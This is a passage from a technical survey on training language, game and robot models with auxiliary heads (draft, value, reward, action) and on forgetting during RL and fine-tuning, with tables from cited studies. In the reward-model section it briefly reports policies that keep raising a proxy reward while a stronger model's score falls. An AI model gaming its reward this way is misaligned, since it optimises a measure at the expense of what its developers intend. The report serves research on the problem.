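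The experiments used 200 steps of mathematics training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for MiMo-7B-RL (7 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion).

| Training of the draft head | MiMo-7B-RL | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Detached | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| Joint, cross-entropy | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Joint, policy loss with fixed coefficient | 57.4 | 64.4 |
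| Joint, policy loss with adaptive coefficient | 61.7 | 67.6 |

Letting the cross-entropy gradient reach the backbone lowered both models' scores by about 11 points, even with a coefficient of 0.1. On AIME 2024, a difficult competition with 30 questions, MiMo-7B-RL scored 16.1%, compared with 45.3% under detached training. Training with the fixed policy loss scored slightly higher than detached training on AIME 2024 after 30 steps (48.9% against 48.3%), but lower at the end (38.9% against 45.3%).

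The adaptive coefficient had the best average on both models, though its advantage over detached training is less certain than the harm from cross-entropy. More than half of the 2.8-point gain on MiMo-7B-RL comes from AIME 2025, where 10 points is three questions. The average gain on the other five benchmarks is 1.3 points.

The theory also explains the direction of these results better than their size. It gives a lower bound on the reward's improvement, so a negative anchor term weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that the reward will fall. The penalty grows with the square of λ, so it should be 100 times as large at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.1 if nothing else changes. Yet for the fixed policy loss, the average score on MiMo-7B-RL was 57.4 at 0.1 and 56.6 at 1. Even with the smallest coefficient, the score stayed below the detached level.

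Evidence that the gradients agree early in training is mixed too. Wang and colleagues plot the absolute value of the inner product, which declines over the run, and note that the signed values average near zero. The adaptive coefficient can therefore be negative at some steps, when it pushes the backbone in a direction that raises the draft head's loss. It also shrinks towards zero late in training, so the method becomes more like detachment. The coefficient is designed to raise the reward, and the benchmark scores do not show whether it also produces better drafts.

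A single-step bound may also miss damage that builds up over many steps. Wang and colleagues use the gradient of ln π as a stand-in for the draft head's gradient. It averages exactly zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always add up to 1, so it is pure noise and tends to cancel over many steps. A real draft head's cross-entropy gradient does not generally average to zero, so it can keep pushing the hidden states in the same direction. Over hundreds of steps, these pushes can add up even if each is nearly at right angles to the reward gradient.

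Pretraining tolerates this pressure better, possibly because its corpus is fixed, so the backbone can lower the draft loss only by predicting that text better. In RL, the policy generates the text on which the draft head trains. If an update makes that text more repetitive, the next batch is easier to draft, and the loss can fall while the answers get worse.

### How a high acceptance length can hide a ruined policy

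He and colleagues' joint run on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which also used cross-entropy, had the highest acceptance length in the comparison, but the policy lost every skill the benchmarks tested.

| Mathematics run, 200 steps | Acceptance length | AMC23 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen head | 2.65 | 80.5 | 55.0 |
| Detached, cross-entropy | 3.18 | 84.7 | 57.9 |
| Joint, cross-entropy | 3.99 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

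With three drafts per cycle, the maximum acceptance length is 4, so nearly every draft passed. The joint run on programming also scored zero on unseen tasks by the end, with an acceptance length of 3.42.

Acceptance measures whether the draft head agrees with the policy, not whether the answers are right. In frozen and detached training, only the reward changes the policy, so the draft loss can only move the head's distribution towards the policy's. In joint training, the draft loss can also move the policy towards whatever the head finds easy to predict. For example, even a weak head can learn to match a policy that repeats one token with near certainty.

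Speculative decoding doesn't protect against a broken policy, because it reproduces whatever policy it is given exactly. Generation speed doesn't reliably indicate a broken policy either. Compared with the frozen runs, the joint run generated answers almost twice as fast on programming but slightly more slowly on mathematics.

Even in a healthy run, acceptance can rise without the head improving. In the Qwen team's RL runs on reasoning tasks, it rose mainly because the policy's entropy fell. Acceptance can also fall because the policy is exploring more varied answers, which may be what the training is meant to encourage. Engineers therefore need the policy's scores on unseen tasks, and preferably its entropy, to interpret a change in acceptance length.

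### What laboratories do

Laboratories that describe how they handle draft heads in RL generally prevent the draft loss from updating the backbone. Wang and colleagues report that the documentation of veRL and slime, two widely used RL frameworks, warns that joint training can cause severe degradation and recommends detached training. Robot developers use the same kind of stop-gradient to prevent an action head's loss from updating a backbone.

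*GLM-5* (2026) describes using multi-token prediction within slime to speed up generation during RL, especially for multi-turn tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, the GLM-5 team detached the heads during this training, and the coding company Cursor trained the heads of its Composer 2 model with detached cross-entropy. Intern-S2-Preview also uses detached updates. The Qwen team trains its heads before RL and then freezes them.

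NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes three stages of RL followed by a stage called "MTP healing" (MTP stands for multi-token prediction). In this stage, the model answers prompts from the earlier RL training, and the draft heads learn to predict those answers while all other weights stay frozen. NVIDIA found that this significantly improved the heads' accuracy. Because healing changes only the draft heads, it cannot harm the text head or any other output, but it also cannot reverse any change that RL has made to the hidden states. It happens after RL, so it cannot speed up the RL run itself.

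Galron and colleagues later trained the released model's draft head further, again with everything else frozen. During training, they randomly mixed the backbone's hidden states with the head's own outputs to prepare the head for using those outputs when drafting. With seven drafts per cycle and greedy decoding, the acceptance length rose from 3.45 to 4.32. Acceptance rose only from 81% to 83% at the first position, but from 41% to 75% at the seventh. This suggests that most of the remaining weakness came from how the head had learned to draft several tokens in a row, since a head that handled the new hidden states poorly should also have done badly at the first position. NVIDIA has since made this extra training a standard step for three later Nemotron models.

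The head's acceptance length also depended on its training text. It was 4.23 when the head learned from answers written by the frozen model and 3.99 when it learned from the answers already in the dataset. A draft head has to predict what its own policy will write, even where that differs from a reference answer.

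## Value, reward and robot-action heads

A draft head imitates the text head, so both need much the same information from the backbone. A value head instead predicts how much reward is still to come. In video games and simulated robots, where the network often starts from random weights, the backbone has to learn features for both outputs at once.

### Why the two losses conflict

A network that plays a maze game from images has to locate the character, the walls and the exit, both to choose a direction and to estimate its future score. If the policy and the value estimate share a backbone, each can use what the other's loss teaches the backbone about the image. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, suggest that this sharing matters most for images and often matters little for inputs with few dimensions.

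With a shared network, the training code also has to weight the two losses, and at any weighting, progress on one can interfere with the other. Both losses normally use the same data for the same number of passes, although the best number differs. In Cobbe and colleagues' tests, PPO did best with three passes over each batch. When they trained the two outputs separately, the policy needed only one pass, which suggests that the extra passes had only been helping the value estimate.

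The policy (the "actor") and the value function (the "critic") may need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns a reward for each correct decision, and the episode ends early if it accepts a faulty part. To act well, the actor only needs to know whether the current part is faulty, so two hidden states would be enough. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, which the actor can ignore. A hidden state that contained only what the critic needs would not be enough to choose the right action.

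Garcin and colleagues looked for this specialization in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained PPO agents with shared and separate backbones, then estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and several other quantities. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The table shows how these estimates changed when each output had its own backbone.

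| What the hidden states reveal | Policy's backbone | Critic's backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row affects how well the policy copes with new levels, because a policy that recognizes its level can memorize what to do there. Garcin and colleagues prove that

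average return on training levels − average return on all levels ≤ √(2D²·I(Z;L)/n)

where I(Z;L) is the mutual information between the policy's hidden state and the level, n is the number of training levels, and the values lie between −D/2 and D/2. Features that help the critic by identifying the level therefore weaken this guarantee for the policy.

The second row is surprising because no value loss reaches the policy's separate backbone. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to the data. The critic's estimates determine the advantages, which lead the policy towards situations that contain more information about future reward. The policy's backbone did not extract a significantly larger share of the available information. The critic therefore still influences what the policy learns to do, even though separate weights block its gradient.

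### An anchor that protects the policy

Cobbe and colleagues' Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) shares features without making the policy and value losses interfere with each other at every step. The policy and the critic are separate networks, but the policy network also has its own value head. This head only shapes the policy's features, and the advantages come from the critic.

Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the algorithm performs 32 rounds of PPO, with each network trained on its own loss. In the auxiliary phase, it makes six passes over all the data from those rounds and trains the policy network on

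L_joint = ½ E[(V(s) − V_target(s))²] + β E[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))]

Here s is a game state, V is the extra value head's estimate, and π_old is the policy just before the phase began. The first term adds information about value to the policy's backbone. The second, the cloning term, penalizes any change in the policy's action probabilities. Cobbe and colleagues set its coefficient β to 1. Because π_old comes first in the divergence, the penalty is especially large if the policy stops using an action it used before.

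Unlike the anchors on draft heads, which protected an unrewarded output, this anchor protects the rewarded one. The policy can still improve because the algorithm copies the current policy to π_old before each auxiliary phase.

Over 100 million time steps, PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues had tuned PPO's loss weights and number of passes, which made the comparison demanding. A single-network version of PPG did almost as well. It blocks the value gradient at the last shared layer during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling when the value gradient reaches the backbone, and a second network is not essential.

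Some interference remains even with the cloning term. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of policy updates between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32 and found that performance suffered when the phases came too often. They suspect that each phase disturbs the policy's training. This may happen because the cloning term compares only action probabilities on stored states. The network's features can change while those probabilities stay the same, and the next reward gradient may then have a different effect.

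The two Procgen studies have conflicting results for ordinary PPO. Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing parameters between the policy and the value function was critical, while Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks scored higher on both training and new levels. Their separate networks also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. They used a limited set of training levels, but it is unclear whether this explains the difference.

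They do offer an explanation for why value training helps the policy in PPG. Each auxiliary phase uses data from many policy updates, so its batches are much larger and more varied than PPO's. In their experiments, extra value training improved the agent only when the batches were large and diverse. Varied data makes the backbone more likely to learn features that predict value in any level, rather than features that identify a particular level.

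### Blocking the critic's gradient

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky et al., 2025) reports that sharing a transformer backbone between the policy and the critic failed completely. The transformer was trained with TD3, an algorithm in which the critic estimates the return of a movement and the policy learns to produce movements with high estimates. The paper compares three setups on simulated movement tasks: separate backbones, a shared backbone with the critic's gradient blocked, and a shared backbone that received both gradients.

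With both gradients, performance collapsed and the gradient's length grew continuously to extreme values. The detached version stayed stable and performed about as well as separate backbones, while using fewer computing resources. Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflict between the two objectives. The growing gradients are evidence of instability, but showing that the two gradients pointed in opposing directions would require measuring the angle between them. In TD3, the critic also learns partly from its own later estimates, so its errors could compound in a way that they would not with a fixed target.

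Training a value function on a shared backbone can do more damage in a pretrained language model, because the backbone already contains useful features. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* therefore gives the value function its own network, and supports this choice with an ablation (an experiment that changes one component at a time). The value network starts with weights copied from the reward model, which could already score finished summaries. The separate network requires more memory, since the policy, reward model and value network are all the same size, up to 6.7 billion parameters each.

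*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model before the RL run, using the human preference data that would normally train a reward model, then freezes it and uses it as the critic. The paper argues that learning the critic during the run adds no information, because RL brings in no new human judgements. However, a frozen critic can go out of date as the policy improves, just as a frozen value head can.

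### Reward models that keep a text head

A reward model has a similar problem before RL begins. Developers usually take a language model, replace its text head with a new reward head, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. For a preferred answer with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂, the loss is

L_reward = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The new head starts with random weights, so its early gradients can distort features that the backbone learned in pretraining.

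Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the text head and train both heads on the same hidden states:

L = (1 − α)L_reward + αL_text

In the simplest version, the text loss raises the probability of the preferred answer, which requires no extra data or second model. The reward head is the output that matters here, and the text head keeps the hidden states useful.

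The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, chose the preferred answer. The first test resembles the training data, while HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain different kinds of questions and answers.

| Training of the reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, 400,000 pairs | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
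| Reward loss only, 400,000 pairs | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Reward and text losses, 400,000 pairs | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Reward loss only, 40,000 pairs | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Reward and text losses, 40,000 pairs | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data and with few training pairs. On both unfamiliar tests, a model trained with the text loss on 40,000 pairs beat one trained without it on ten times as many. Freezing the backbone protected the old features but gave the lowest accuracy in the table on familiar data and HHH-Alignment, so the backbone needed to change. Averaging the scores of three reward models came close to the text loss, with 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench, but each model had to be trained separately.

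These gains carried over to RL. Yang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on the weaker models' scores and treated the scores of a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. With the ordinary reward models, the stronger model's score began to fall early in training while the score that PPO was maximizing kept rising. With the reward models trained using the text loss, both scores rose.

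The text loss may improve accuracy by preserving old features, as intended. But it also trains the backbone to write the kind of answer that people prefer, which is new information about the task and could also explain the improvement. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Insulating the backbone of a robot model

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on web images and text, then add an action expert, a smaller network that takes this backbone's internal states as input and outputs movements. The action expert is much larger than the heads described so far but has the same role. It also starts from random weights, so its early gradients can damage the backbone, just as a new reward head's can.

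One solution is to generate movements as text tokens, which the backbone can learn without an action expert, but generating tokens one at a time is slow. π0-FAST, which works this way, generates new movements only 1.3 times a second, compared with 10 times for π0, which has an action expert. The expert in π0 learns through flow matching to turn random noise into a smooth sequence of movements in a few steps.

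Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine the two approaches. Their method, which they developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has three parts:

- The action expert's gradient does not reach the backbone.
- The backbone learns to predict the same movements as tokens, although the robot never generates these tokens in use.
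- Training also includes general vision-language data, such as image captions and questions about pictures.

The loss is L = L_token + αL_flow. The backbone and the expert interact only through attention, in which the expert compares its own queries with the backbone's keys and then combines the backbone's values (vectors, unrelated to the value estimates above). Backpropagation treats those keys and values as constants, so L_flow changes only the expert's weights. This means α no longer has to balance the two losses' effects on the backbone, and Driess and colleagues set it to 1.

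This is detached training, except that the backbone also learns from a token loss, which trains it to represent movements without receiving gradients from an untrained expert. This additional training is essential, since the robots scored 0% with a frozen backbone. Features learned from web images and text were not enough for precise control.

Other ablations tested the gradient block, with mixed results. On a task of putting household items into a drawer in an unfamiliar setting, the model had trouble following instructions when the expert's gradient could reach the backbone. On a table-clearing task, the jointly trained model did well when trained on one type of robot but completed less of the task when trained on many types.

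The vision-language data seems to protect some of the same knowledge as the gradient block. Removing the data reduced the insulated model's task completion only slightly but had a larger effect on how well the jointly trained model followed instructions. With the data included, the jointly trained model could follow instructions well too. The data also helped the robot handle objects it had not seen before.

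The insulated model also trained faster than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. Insulation may not explain the whole difference, because π0 also trains without the token loss and the vision-language data. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the insulated model's advantage was small compared with the uncertainty.

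### Separating the gradient from the action tokens

Driess and colleagues did not test blocking the gradient without action tokens, so their results can't show whether blocking it is useful in itself. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) vary gradient blocking and the use of action tokens independently, and include vision-language data in every condition. Their driving model has a 2-billion-parameter backbone, and their robot-arm experiments use MolmoAct2 and a re-implementation of π0.5.

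The table shows how much of the route or task each version completed in simulation. In two of the driving experiments, either the backbone or the expert trained alone before joint training began.

| Model and training order | Blocked, with tokens | Allowed, with tokens | Blocked, no tokens | Allowed, no tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both from the start | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
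| Driving, backbone first | 64.8% | 64.6% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Driving, expert first | 59.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Robot arm, π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Without action tokens, letting the expert's gradient into the backbone helped in all five comparisons. This makes sense, because blocking it leaves the backbone with no direct training in how to act. With tokens, the gradient still helped in four of the five, though usually by less. Hancock and colleagues conclude that the tokens and the expert's gradient can partly substitute for each other, and that insulation should not be the default.

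In a test on recorded drives, letting the gradient through reduced the error in the predicted path by about a quarter without tokens but made little difference with them. It did change how far the model with tokens got when it had to drive, so researchers who measured only the path error could have concluded that the choice doesn't matter.

The study also checked whether joint training damaged the driving model's language. Before each movement, this model generates a short explanation of what it has detected and what it plans to do. With both parts trained from the start and with action tokens, an automatic judge accepted 64.7% of the explanations from the insulated model and 64.9% from the joint one. This suggests that the expert's gradient did not harm a language skill that was still covered by the training data. The result is only weak evidence about skills outside those data, or about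 training without the vision-language examples.

Each result comes from a single training run, and none involved a physical robot. When one part had trained first and the model used action tokens, joint training increased progress but also led to more collisions for which the car was at fault. Scores in the robot-arm tests were low, and more data might change the result. A published π0.5 model, trained on far more robot data with insulation and tokens, reached 40.0%, though under a different testing protocol.

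The source of the gradient may matter as much as whether it reaches the backbone. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an affordance head, which predicts where in the image the gripper will next make contact. The movement loss always trained the backbone, and the experiment varied whether the affordance loss did too.

| Success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark | All tasks | Goal tasks |
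|---|---|---|
| No affordance head | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| Affordance gradient reaches the backbone | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Affordance gradient blocked, best version | 96.2% | 96.2% |

In the goal tasks, the robot depends heavily on the instruction to know what to do. Even with the affordance gradient, it had 100% success on tasks that mainly involve recognizing an object, so the damage seems specific to understanding instructions. These results are probably less precise than they look in the table, because the run with the gradient came from a preliminary configuration and each condition had only one random seed.

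Blocking the gradient left the head without a direct effect on the robot's movements, so An and colleagues added a connection from the head to the action expert. The connection stayed weak when its weights started at zero, and success was about 94%. With random starting weights, the expert learned to use the connection and success rose to about 96%. A detached head can therefore still help the main output by passing information forwards.

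These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Hancock and colleagues. In their study, the gradient came from the task that the tests measured, and vision-language examples kept training the backbone's other skills. The affordance gradient came from a side task, and the robot demonstrations included no vision-language examples.

### From imitation to online reinforcement learning

The evidence on knowledge insulation and affordance heads comes from imitation learning, where models learn to reproduce a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. The results may not carry over to online RL, since in the draft-head experiments a joint loss that worked well in pretraining ruined the policy during RL.

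PPG and the TD3 experiments did use online RL, and they compared ways of routing the value gradient, but their networks were learning games and simulated movements and had no large pretrained backbone to protect. *ADAPT* is closer to the case of interest because it applies online PPO to a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model with a detached value head. In the hardest acoustic setting, success in familiar scenes rose from 62.9% after supervised training to 67.4% after RL. The ablations vary the audio adapter, the reward and the agent's record of past actions, but the value head is always detached, so the effect of detaching it wasn't measured.

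Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested two anchors during online PPO on OpenVLA, an open model that outputs robot movements as tokens. They froze the original weights and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the network's layers. One anchor was a KL penalty towards a policy trained on demonstrations, and the other mixed those demonstrations into the RL updates.

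| Training | RL steps | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, starting from the demonstration policy | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with demonstrations mixed in | 1 million | 91% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

With the KL penalty, the policy reached the same level in half as many steps. The penalty worked better than just starting from the demonstration policy, which suggests that it guided learning as well as providing a good initial policy. It did not raise the final level above that of the longer PPO run.

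The best version kept the penalty's coefficient at 0.6 for the first 100,000 steps, then reduced it to zero by step 300,000. Keeping it at 0.6 throughout lowered success in familiar conditions from 93% to 86%, perhaps because the penalty kept pulling the policy towards demonstrations it could already outperform. A starting coefficient of 0.1 gave only 68%, worse than PPO without an anchor, but each setting had only one or two training runs, so this result may be noise.

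Both anchors act on the robot's movements, the same output that the reward measures. Poyarkov and colleagues tested new instructions, scenes and movements, but not whether the model could still describe a picture or answer a question. The adapter partly protects those skills, because removing it restores the original network exactly. But while it is active, any other head receives hidden states that RL has changed.

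## Skills and calibration lost within the text output

A language model uses the same backbone and text head for different skills, such as solving equations, translating and refusing dangerous requests. Engineers can't protect translation from a mathematics reward by freezing or detaching a head, because translation has no head of its own.

### From a change of style to a wrong answer

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the text head's contribution with a mathematical model whose hidden states never change. The right answer to each question is one of two meanings, and the model can express each meaning in several ways. It outputs the expression with the highest score.

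Suppose the right answer to an old question is yes. The model gives "yes" and "Yes." a score of 1.0 each, and "no" and "No." a score of 0.8 each. It then learns a new task from a teacher that is always right but writes "No." more often than "no", and writes "yes" and "Yes." equally often. Learning this pattern might raise the score of "No." on the old question by 0.3 and lower that of "no" by the same amount. The average score for each meaning is unchanged, but "No." now has the highest score, 1.1, so the model gets the old question wrong.

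A reward for correctness alone is the same for both forms of a right answer. If the model starts with no preference between them, following the exact reward gradient never creates one. Liang and colleagues prove that RL then keeps perfect accuracy on the old task, while supervised training introduces errors. The proof requires that both tasks follow the same rule, that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, and that the new task's hidden states do not average to zero.

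This explains how a model can forget even when every training example is correct. It doesn't guarantee that RL is safe in practice, because real models start with strong preferences for certain wordings, RL estimates its gradient from a limited number of samples, and the hidden states change too.

### How to measure a loss

A model that scores 70% before and after training may have gone from right to wrong on 12% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 12%. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore test both versions on the same questions and count those that go from right to wrong.

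On multiple-choice exams, some of these changes are only luck. A model that guesses every answer to a four-choice exam will go from right to wrong on about 19% of the questions between two attempts. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share due to guessing as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the accuracies and k is the number of choices. With an accuracy of 70% both times and four choices, this is 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 3%, so 9 of the 12 percentage points would count as forgetting.

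The correction makes some published losses much smaller. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 13 released reasoning models with the models they came from. Averaged over three benchmarks, each had lost between 6.1% and 16.0% of the questions. On GPQA, a four-choice science exam, the RL-trained DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 15.7%, but by the formula, guessing accounts for 13.6 points of that. The same model lost 2.4% and 6.4% on the two mathematics benchmarks, where lucky guesses are rarer.

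The formula assumes that a model either always answers a question correctly or guesses at random, so it doesn't remove every kind of noise. If a model samples its answers and solves a problem half the time, that problem will go from right to wrong between two tests a quarter of the time, even without training. Testing the original model twice would show how many such changes to expect.

To compare two training methods fairly, researchers also need to match how much each improves the trained task, since a method that improves nothing is unlikely to damage anything. They need to run each method with several random seeds, because results can vary between runs.

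### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval (following instructions about an answer's form), MMLU and Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic). After each run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, a set of mathematics problems and two safety benchmarks.

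In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model. RL used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows changes in percentage points for the two larger models.

| Model and trained task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
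| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Conversational ability followed the same pattern. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on MMLU reduced this to 11.6%, while RL on MMLU left it at 41.2%.

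Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current policy has just generated. Simpler RL without GRPO's advantage estimates also caused little forgetting in most cases, and removing the KL penalty rarely mattered. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training questions). Answers from the original model did not give the same protection. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama learned MMLU from its own original answers, its other scores fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers. The unfamiliar style of another model's answers therefore can't fully explain the forgetting.

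On-policy data may protect other skills only if the policy can already do something close to the new task. In a simulation with simple probability distributions, Chen and colleagues found that RL also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the policy initially produced.

The experiments gave supervised training and RL the same starting model, questions and number of epochs, but did not match their gains on the trained task. Countdown is the least fair of the three comparisons because its supervised answers also lacked the reasoning steps that RL allowed the model to write. Training on bare solutions may teach a model to stop writing out its reasoning, which would hurt almost every other task.

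The learning rate is another possible cause. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of the Llama experiments with three seeds each. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they took a supervised learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ from Chen and colleagues' released training script, which was ten times the rate they used for GRPO. They then changed only the supervised learning rate and batch size, and on MMLU they cut the rate to a fifth and the batch from 128 examples to 16.

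| Model and trained task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In each pair, the first number is the change on the trained task and the second is the average change on the others. Most of the forgetting in the original comparison came from the supervised settings. GRPO still did better on the smaller model, retaining more in both experiments and learning more of MMLU.

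Joshi and colleagues' comparison favours supervised training because they tuned it for retention but ran GRPO with a single configuration per task. GRPO's gain on MMLU with the larger model also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Ranking the two methods fairly would require tuning each one for gain and retention together.

The score used to choose training settings can matter as much as the training method. When Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions, choosing the supervised settings by chemistry score alone gained 2.2 more points in chemistry than choosing them for both chemistry and other skills, but lost 7.1 more points on other skills. The size of the weight changes did not noticeably differ between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it.

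Retuning did not remove the trade-off on every task. Joshi and colleagues tested self-distillation, an on-policy alternative to RL in which the teacher is a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer. It performed about as well as supervised training on chemistry and tool use. But on questions from the American bar exam, when other skills could lose no more than 3 points, supervised training gained only 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

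### Which skills suffer most

Supervised fine-tuning often causes large losses of general skills in models that people download. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 16 popular mathematics and coding models, and three nutrition models of their own, with their parent models. Scores for general skills fell by 33.2 points on average. The nutrition models, trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal from its description, often gave estimates for text unrelated to food. They recognized such text as unrelated 22.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for their parent models.

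Harmon and colleagues found only low to moderate forgetting in nearly 30 combinations of model and training, with larger losses in knowledge and culture. Their results may differ from Tang and colleagues' because they used multiple-choice questions, while Tang and colleagues mostly tested whether models followed instructions, kept to the user's language and answered questions about a text. Joshi and colleagues' experiments, which included both kinds of test, support this explanation. At the highest learning rate, scores on free-form writing, code, mathematics and safety fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer choices fell by 3 to 8 points.

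An exam can therefore miss much of the damage, which may affect the model's ability to use its knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. However, neither survey of released models can rank training methods, because the models also differ in their data, length of training and how much they learned.

In controlled experiments, RL with automatically checked answers causes only small losses on other tasks. Across the 16 GRPO experiments that Chen, Joshi and their colleagues report, the average change on other tasks never exceeded 3.4 points and was below 1 point in 12 of them. The models could still have gotten worse on particular questions, since these are averages, and the runs were short, with at most 13,000 training questions and two epochs. RL from human preferences, however, caused regressions on standard benchmarks in OpenAI's InstructGPT.

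### Problems solved and lost again

RL can also make a model worse at the skill being rewarded. If all the sampled answers to a question are correct, that question contributes nothing to a GRPO update, but other questions keep changing the weights. Training doesn't correct any resulting decline on the first question until it comes up again and the policy gets some of the answers wrong.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*. During GRPO, accuracy on the validation problems levelled off after about 100 steps, but new successes were hiding continual losses. The number of problems that the policy had once solved but now got wrong kept rising, reaching about 190.

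They then added a review queue called ReMind. Every five steps, it replaces a tenth of the batch with questions that the policy had previously answered correctly every time. The policy writes new answers to them, and any question with a wrong answer goes back into the queue. Reviews make up about 2% of all training questions. The number of lost problems fell to about 155, although the policy had solved about as many problems at some point as it had without the queue. The average score on eight benchmarks was 64.06%, compared with 60.25% for ordinary GRPO.

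Three more ReMind runs averaged 64.18%, but ordinary GRPO was run only once. Reviewing randomly chosen old questions gave 62.92%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the questions the policy had begun to forget.

Some of the apparent losses may be noise. Of 1,275 reviews of fully solved questions, 269 (21%) produced at least one wrong answer, but a policy with a constant 97% chance of answering correctly would get at least one of eight answers wrong 22% of the time. A more careful test sampled 64 answers per problem. Among problems that the original model solved sometimes but less than half the time, the model trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving 11.0% entirely, compared with 6.8% for GRPO with review.

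Supervised training has the same instability. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, using GRPO and supervised training separately, and saved eight versions during each run. They tested the versions on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With GRPO, between 6.4% and 17.4% of the 500 problems were solved by an earlier version but not by the last. With supervised training, the share was between 14.2% and 29.8%, and it was higher than with GRPO for every model. On harder olympiad problems, however, the share was higher with GRPO for two of the three models.

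### Confidence as an unrewarded output
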